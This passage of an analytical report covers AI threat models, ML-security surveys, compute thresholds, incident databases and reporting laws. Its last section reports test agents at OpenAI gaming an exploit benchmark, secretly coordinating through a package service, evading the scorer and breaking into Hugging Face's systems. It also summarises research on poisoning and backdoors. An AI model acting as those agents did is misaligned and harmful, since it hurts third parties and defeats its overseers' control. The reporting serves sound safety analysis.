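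These theories describe models in terms of training, as Betley recommends, but they also explain how something resembling a goal could emerge from many small patterns. The idea of a fixed goal written by programmers has held up poorly. The worry that a system could score well on its makers' tests while pursuing something they didn't intend has held up much better. Neither the o3 experiment nor the theories show a model seeking resources or protecting itself.

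### Attackers in machine-learning security research

Academic security researchers also work with an invented figure, the attacker. They specify what the attacker knows, wants and can change, then measure how much damage he can do.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked these specifications against practice. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry about who could reach their data and models. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks.

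| Attack | What the attacker does | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data to make a model less accurate | Alters 10–30% of the data (13 of 16 papers) | Under 11% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor | Plants a trigger in training that causes a chosen error later | Alters 10–30% of the data (20 of 32 papers) | 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the inputs in use |
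| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it | Often has full access to the model | 4.1% allowed this; 34.6% allowed attacks without access to the model |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending it queries | Sends 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12% set a limit in that range |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Can send inputs and see outputs | 37.3% allowed this |
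| Attribute inference | Extracts hidden facts about the training data | Can read the model's internal parameters | 7.7% had made their model public |

All six attacks were possible in at least one real setting, so none of the threat models was purely hypothetical. But researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than real systems give them. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the results, and the next most common, at 25.1%, gave them no access.

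The mismatch in queries is smaller than the table suggests. Another 15.6% of participants set no limit on queries, so an attack that needs 1,000 would also work on their models, bringing the total to about 24% of models. Practitioners could also be exposed without giving anyone access. Almost half of them had fine-tuned models from other organisations, and an attacker could have planted a backdoor in one of those models beforehand.

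This case fails the second step of the test. Nothing in the survey suggests that companies once let outsiders alter a third of their training data and then stopped, so the assumption was probably unrealistic from the start. It is also defensible, because a safeguard that works against an attacker with full access should work against a weaker one. The assumption becomes misleading when readers take a successful attack in a paper as a sign that ordinary companies face the same danger.

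*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found some real cases of evasion and poisoning, but the participants seemed to worry more about familiar problems, such as poor access control and the theft of computing resources. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the literature and noted that most research on attacks concerned evasion, while practitioners worried most about poisoning and model theft. Researchers also tended to study models by themselves, although companies run them inside larger systems.

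The 2023 survey is now dated too. Its six attacks didn't include prompt injection, which OWASP's experts ranked first in 2026. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, which was reasonable because they wanted answers from people who handled models and data directly. OWASP's 2026 incident data is the better guide to real attacks on language-model products, and it supports the experts more on excessive agency than on prompt injection.

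Newer research has also changed what a realistic poisoning attack looks like. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with about 250 documents. For the largest model, that was roughly 0.00016% of the training text. Older papers assumed that attackers controlled far more of the training data than they usually could, but attackers may need far less. Poisoning can therefore be a realistic risk even if no outsider can alter 10% of a company's data.

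### Guidance written for classifiers and chatbots

Before 2022 most companies used AI for a single job, such as deciding whether a payment looked fraudulent. Engineers call a model that sorts inputs into categories a *classifier*. Much official guidance dates from that period or shortly afterwards, and has since had to cover general-purpose models, which can do many jobs, and then agents.

| Document | Date | System the authors mainly had in mind | General-purpose models added | Agents added |
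|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission's proposal | April 2021 | Software with a stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants | No | No |
| EU AI Act, final text | June 2024 | The same, plus general-purpose models | Yes, in a separate chapter | Not by name, though the definition of AI covers "varying levels of autonomy" |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | July 2024, in a profile for generative AI | Planned as security overlays, with no draft for agents by October 2026 |
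| OWASP list for language-model applications | August 2023 | An application built on a language model, sometimes with plug-ins | From the start | Excessive agency from the start; a separate list for agents in December 2025 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OWASP published its first list of risks for large language model applications eight months later, the EU adopted the final text of its AI Act after about 18 months, and NIST published its generative AI profile after 20. The EU's original proposal, published in April 2021, was arguably out of date when it appeared, because developers had been able to use GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, since June 2020.

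The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI about a week after ChatGPT's release, so its officials must have started drafting them before the release. The European Parliament added its own version in June 2023. Lawmakers therefore saw the problem despite the purpose-based approach, but that approach affected their solution, which kept the original categories and added a separate chapter for the new models.

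The record for agents is more uneven. Hardly any organisations used OpenAI's agent product in August 2025, and OWASP had a list of agent risks by December, before most companies needed one. NIST still had not published its planned overlays for agents more than a year after August 2025. OWASP can publish whenever its volunteers agree, while NIST has to consult widely and the EU needs a majority in Parliament and among governments.

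A document can cover agents without using the word. The AI Act's hiring category applies to agents too, and a company can apply NIST's framework to an agent by asking who is responsible for it and how staff will measure its risks. But the furniture shop would not have learned from either document that its payments agent might issue a refund just because another agent asked for one.

### Thresholds set by training compute

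Legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need a way to identify them. Several have used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. A common approximation is:

*Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters to process each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations.

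Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training such as reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

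Both figures rest on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. In December 2026, Anthropic provided direct evidence against the Californian figure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some had used considerably less than 10²⁶. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

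The figure still covers some models. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the word "most" in the disclosure means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. The disclosure also isn't evidence against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because a model can be below 10²⁶ and still several times above that threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic, his own company, more than most others because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that mainly burden competitors, although claiming to be more efficient is also good publicity.

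A tenfold cut might not last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as developers learn to use it more efficiently. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. CNAS, a US think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, though that figure also includes cheaper hardware.

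Other forecasters worried about the opposite problem, that too many models would exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. These forecasts and Anthropic's disclosure can both be right. As computing power gets cheaper, more unremarkable models exceed a fixed threshold, and as training methods improve, more capable models fall below it. Raising the threshold to exclude the unremarkable models would also exclude more of the capable ones, and lowering it to include the capable models would bring in more unremarkable ones.

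Supporters of compute thresholds anticipated much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using them only as a first filter, to find models that deserve closer examination, and said regulators should update them and add other measures. Compute has advantages for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test of capability.

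The obvious alternatives also rest on assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss much of the recent progress. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each training run.

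The weakness of compute also matters for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train dangerous models on less hardware, inspectors would have to watch many more sites. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train such models.

### Old examples or slow revision

An outdated assumption may survive because authors are anchored to an old example, or only because nobody has revised the document yet. Anchored authors will probably keep the assumption even when they revise, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where people returned to a subject after the systems had changed.

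| Assumption | How it has aged | What people did when they returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers give an AI system a fixed goal | Badly | Cotra and others described trained models instead |
| A system might pursue something its makers didn't intend | Well so far | Researchers found ways to test for it |
| An attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data | Unrealistic from the start | Some researchers tested much smaller amounts |
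| An AI system has one stated purpose | Badly | EU lawmakers kept the categories and added a chapter |
| A chatbot can represent language-model products | Badly | ETSI reprinted the UK's chatbot scenarios in 2025 without adding an agent |
| The most capable models take more than 10²⁶ operations | Badly | California reused the figure in 2025 |

Only the last two rows look much like anchoring. ETSI's committee knew about agents when it reprinted the scenarios, though it may have reprinted them only because reusing finished text is quick.

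California's case involves anchoring to a number, not to an invented system. President Biden set a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By the time California adopted the same figure that autumn, DeepSeek had shown that a strong model could be trained with about a thirtieth as much computation. But legislators may have chosen a high threshold deliberately, to keep the law narrow enough to pass, and Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported the bill. The law requires a state department to recommend any changes to its definitions by January 2027 and annually after that, but the legislature would have to act on them.

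Slow revision explains more of the lag than memorable examples do. NIST's framework isn't built around a memorable example, yet NIST has been slower than OWASP to produce guidance for agents. Cotra could replace the fixed-goal machine with Alex, a hypothetical AI model, by writing a new story. An invented system is one of the easiest parts of a threat model to update, whereas changing a threshold in a statute may require a vote.

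Invented systems can hide an existing problem with a rule. Unicorn AI's training run is well above the threshold in its fictional law, so readers never see what would happen if a company built a highly capable model below that threshold. Anthropic has now built several such models.

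## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Unicorn AI's models exist only in a story, whereas incident databases cover real systems. Incident records may therefore help correct invented systems that have gone out of date, but they are incomplete because an event is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and tells others.

### From an event to a record

Researchers mostly use three public collections of AI incidents. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports. People also review the entries in AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly, so *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative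 AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left it out and analysed 499 incidents from the other two collections.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent e-mails one customer's address to another. For the leak to appear in an incident database, someone has to discover it and trace it to the agent rather than to a careless employee, a journalist has to think it worth a story, and a contributor has to submit that story. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the AI system, so victims may not know that AI was involved.

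These steps can badly distort the counts. Suppose 1,000 deepfake scams and 1,000 leaks by shop agents happen in a year. If victims recognise half the scams and journalists report a tenth of those, the database will record 50 scams. If shops notice one leak in 20 and journalists report one in 50 of those, it will record one leak. Anyone who treated the database as a fair sample would think scams were 50 times as common as leaks.

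Slow harms, such as an illustrator gradually losing work to image generators, are even less likely to appear in incident records. Both collections that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden.

Incident research can also include hypothetical harms. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues imagined the worst case and classified that. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong. They are open about this method, and incomplete reports leave few good options, but their totals include some harms that were only assumed.

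### What developers must report

Reporting laws make the company responsible for telling someone, so a record no longer depends on a journalist's interest.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
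| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury after theft or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
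| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly similar events | 72 hours |

Two of these duties have not taken effect yet. New York's starts in January 2027, and the AI Act's depends on the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Reporting deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. A developer that takes eleven months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with its missing classifiers, could still report it on time.

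The definitions also exclude many near misses. If an agent broke into another company's network and nobody got hurt, its developer would probably have to report a cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. Under California's law, the developer might not have to report anything unless the agent had also deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Nuclear plants have to report much smaller events, which is why regulators can study accident precursors.

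The furniture shop isn't a frontier developer, so neither state law would apply to it. In Europe, it might have to report the leaked address to a data protection authority as a privacy breach, but the leak might never be counted as an AI incident.

California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so outsiders won't be able to check the reports against the news. The emergency office that receives the reports can't order a developer to withdraw a model, though the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that don't file them. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that no government body in the state can act on the reports.

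### Developers' risks, researchers' risks and recorded harms

Incident records can show whether experts worry about the harms that people report. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared three sources. They took developers' views from the *model cards* on Hugging Face, which describe a model and its limits, and researchers' views from the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They took reported harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

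They used the repository's seven categories, the first two of which share a row here:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content; technical failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
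| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly named problems they could see while building a model. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they named, and technical failures and limitations made up 37%. These worries were well founded, since the same categories accounted for 27% and 24% of recorded incidents.

Judging by the incidents, both groups of experts paid too little attention to malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded harms. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but wouldn't help anyone prevent a particular scam. Rao and colleagues think experts miss such harms because the harms depend on how people choose to use a system.

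Socioeconomic and environmental harm shows the opposite gap, making up 18% of the risks researchers identified but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues point out that these harms develop slowly and make the news less often, and they don't accuse researchers of exaggerating. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, like OWASP's defence of prompt injection's high ranking.

The percentages also measure different things. If 18% of the entries in a list of risks concern socioeconomic and environmental harm, that isn't a prediction that 18% of future incidents will involve such harm. The share depends on how the list divides risks, so having four entries for job losses and one for fraud doesn't mean that job losses are expected to be four times as common.

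The developers' figures also rest on little original writing. Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained placeholder text from the template. Most of the others were copied too. In total, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and only 2,672 cards had unique risk content.

Rao and colleagues included all 37,401 mentions of risks in the comparison, even copied ones, because the other two sources can also repeat a risk or harm. The developers' column therefore partly measures which paragraphs people copied most often. It is better evidence that model cards rarely warn of fraud than that developers rarely think about it. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because people who adapt an existing model reuse its documentation.

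The incident column has the same biases as the news. A fake video of a politician makes an easier story than a bank quietly refunding a customer after an AI error. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, and their comparison is still useful for finding neglected harms, though it can't show how common any of them are.

### What changes with 54,386 incidents

A much larger collection reduces the chance that a few entries distort the results, but it still depends on news. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched about 683 million records, mostly news articles, and used language models to find reports of AI incidents. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, more than 60 times as many as Rao and colleagues had. Nearly 30% of these incidents have only one report, while the most widely covered one has 151.

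The two datasets agree on some harms and differ greatly on others:

| Type of harm | Rao and colleagues | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22–24% | 20% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Close to zero | 18% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 12% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 1% | 9% |
| Privacy leaks | 7% | 6% |

A government that set its priorities by incident counts would rank cyberattacks and weapons near the bottom using one dataset and second from the top using the other, RiskNet. The difference might reflect a real increase, since RiskNet includes reports from 2025. But it might also arise because RiskNet lets an incident have several labels and takes about two-thirds of its incident reports from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

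The automated steps in Zhang and colleagues' count of AI incidents also make mistakes. In a test, the filter missed about a quarter of the reports that described actual incidents. The grouping program split 351 known incidents into 476, and if it did so at the same rate throughout the data, the true total would be closer to 40,000. The model that labelled the incidents chose the correct risk level under the EU's AI Act only 54% of the time. The researchers warn that their counts reflect the media they could search, not all the harm that occurred.

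### The rule of three

Neither dataset includes the number of times people used AI without incident, so neither can give a rate of harm. Developers do know how many tests they have run, so if none failed, they can easily calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, and every trial is independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

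*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who has run 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 300 failures in a million uses, though the true number could be zero. Three hundred failures may be acceptable if each is a rude reply, but not if each helps somebody build a weapon.

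The tests may also be less independent than they look. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 10,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The bound then rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if attackers try things that the testers didn't think of.

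*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misplaced confidence. Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for so few trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Engineers had also found damage to seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, which the count of successes left out.

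### Test miles for self-driving cars

The lower the acceptable failure rate, the more failure-free operation the rule of three requires. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

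That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. Testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. The record is least informative about the most serious harms because they are rare. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that a car's injury rate was no worse than a human driver's.

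The choice of 100 cars has drawn criticism. The software engineer Derek Jones pointed out in a mailing-list discussion that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His figure is correct, but Strigini (2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what evidence could justify allowing mass use, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in mass use.

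Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, made a similar argument about aircraft in 1993. Showing from flight hours alone that a new aircraft has less than a one in a billion chance of an accident per hour would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. He thinks it is more realistic to ask how much a period of safe operation adds to the confidence engineers already had. Engineers take precautions when they build a car or an aircraft, so mileage is never the only evidence of its safety. But confidence after a period without accidents depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was.

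### Why a new version weakens the old count

All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally false, but he defends them as a check on overconfidence, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions can't be sound under worse ones.

When AI developers replace a model, they break the assumption that the system in use is the one that was tested. If version 1 passes 10,000 tests and the company then releases version 2, version 2 has, strictly speaking, passed none of them. The company can argue that the two versions are similar, but version 1's results can't establish that.

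A small chance of a bad update can matter more than version 1's record. If there is a 2% chance that version 2 introduces a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, the expected number of failures in a million uses is 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 200. Another billion clean tests of version 1 wouldn't reduce this figure. A few hundred tests of version 2 would probably reveal the fault if it existed. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, told EconoFact (2026) that the costs and benefits of self-driving vehicles are hard to state concretely because the technology is still evolving.

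Incident records can keep safety work focused on old architectures, much as invented systems can. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) collected AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those from the following 20 months. An analyst who relied on incidents up to the end of 2024 would know a lot about chatbots and image generators but very little about agents.

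Rao and colleagues found that AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of recorded harms to January 2025, or no more than eight incidents. This doesn't show that the risk was negligible, mainly because few of the systems in use could carry out long tasks without supervision, so there were few opportunities for such an incident. If agents misbehaved in one task out of 10,000, the same agents would cause ten incidents in 100,000 tasks and 10,000 in 100 million.

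Such behaviour is also easy to miss in the news. When it happens inside a company's own tests, the public learns of it only if the company or an insider discloses it. The low figure wasn't evidence that the risk was high either. It was compatible with a wide range of future rates, and the count ended well before the agent incidents of 2026.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments still have to decide what to do while incident records are limited. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on advanced AI, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal policy".

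Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind this. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect.

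Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, such as releasing certain kinds of model. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited only two of seven jurisdictions, the EU and Brazil, with incident reporting, and Brazil's measure was a bill that had passed only the Senate.

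Some of their arguments are weaker. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, but tobacco companies disputed evidence of deaths that had already happened, and no comparable record of AI catastrophes existed. They also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

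Their defence of compute thresholds is also weaker now. They reasoned that a mistake would only create unnecessary paperwork for a few companies. Anthropic has since built highly capable models below California's threshold, and a developer with only such models would have no duty to report incidents involving them.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and co-authors argued that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested after his veto, recommended a system for reporting incidents. Three months later he signed SB 53, which includes one.

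People still disagree about whether a government should restrict a model before anyone has recorded serious harm from it. The rule of three suggests that the answer should depend on the harm. Waiting for recorded harm is reasonable with a tool that sorts job applications, because its mistakes are frequent enough to count and people can correct many of them. But it is a poor policy for an event that could kill thousands of people, because no practical number of uneventful years could show that the risk was low enough. Anyone who proposes a precaution against such an event still has to argue that the event is plausible.

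### Matching old incidents to new products

Finding past incidents that resemble a new product is one way to get more from a thin record. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, which compares 10,443 products with 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC. In the original version, a language model described each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. RiskLens then scores each incident by how many features it shares with the product, weighting some more heavily, and by how similar the descriptions are. It shows the five highest-scoring incidents and scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product.

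For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler method that compared only the text suggested a dispute over how Adobe trained an image generator. Although a chatbot and a wallet do different things, the chatbot case is more useful to the wallet's designers because it shows them a specific failure, one customer seeing another's data.

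GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated RiskLens's suggestion above the simpler method's in 86% of 246 comparisons, and in 85% of 150 comparisons for products that appeared later. But GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train RiskLens. One of the researchers checked 50 comparisons and reached the same verdict in 86% of them, which is reassuring but isn't an independent test. In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using the system. The study had no control group, so spending longer on the plans could have had the same effect.

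RiskLens gives the type of technology more weight than any other feature. This makes sense for a mature product, but for a new agent it favours the few incidents that already involve agents over older cases that might be just as relevant. RiskLens also recommends five incidents by default, even if none is a good match. A designer can use these incidents to add possible failures to a threat model, but not to estimate how often those failures will occur.

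### Pricing attacks that have not happened

When there is no similar incident, analysts can still estimate what an invented one would cost. American insurers do this for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2017 all but the smallest participating insurers have had to answer an annual *data call*, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them.

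The scenarios are very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The Treasury supplied the coordinates, the weight of the explosive and the direction of the wind, so insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

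In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*, reports a modelled insured loss of $14.6 billion, 88% of it in a type of coverage that the TRIA programme wasn't designed to handle. The 88% figure may be more useful than the total, because it exposes a gap that Congress could close before an attack. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported in September that both chambers had approved seven-year extensions of the programme but disagreed on key thresholds.

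In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and insurers already have the staff and models to estimate losses. Many of the losses would also be familiar, since a power cut costs a factory roughly the same whether an AI system or a storm causes it. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than a bomb and set off disasters that the scenario left out.

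They also expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible events. The data call couldn't do this by itself, because it asks how much an attack would cost and not how likely it is. A basic insurance model needs both:

*Expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event*

If the Virginia attack had a one in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected insured loss would be $146 million a year, compared with $1.46 million if the chance were one in 10,000. *Dark Speculation* asks underwriters to estimate probabilities, and recommends that the underwriters be independent of the people who write the scenarios, so that nobody has to judge the likelihood of their own story. But the underwriters would have little data to base those probabilities on.

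Insurers also estimate only the losses they insure. An AI system that helped a government suppress its opponents might produce hardly any claims, so a ranking by insured loss would put it near the bottom. Even the loss estimates for terrorism are largely untested, because the programme has never paid a claim.

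## The agent incidents of 2026 compared with earlier scenarios

No real claim has yet tested the US Treasury's terrorism scenarios, but events in July 2026 tested several earlier scenarios about AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, agents at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Both cases began as routine tests of hacking ability.

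### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. They could still download software packages through a shared internal service, and some found that they could use it to leave messages for each other.

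For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used this unofficial message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

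Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only partly to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags would have been enough without the break-in.

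The unsolvable exercises seem to have mattered a great deal. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

The agents got in through previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had left exposed on the internet. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

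Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents on 19 July. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July.

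OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in this way, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face.

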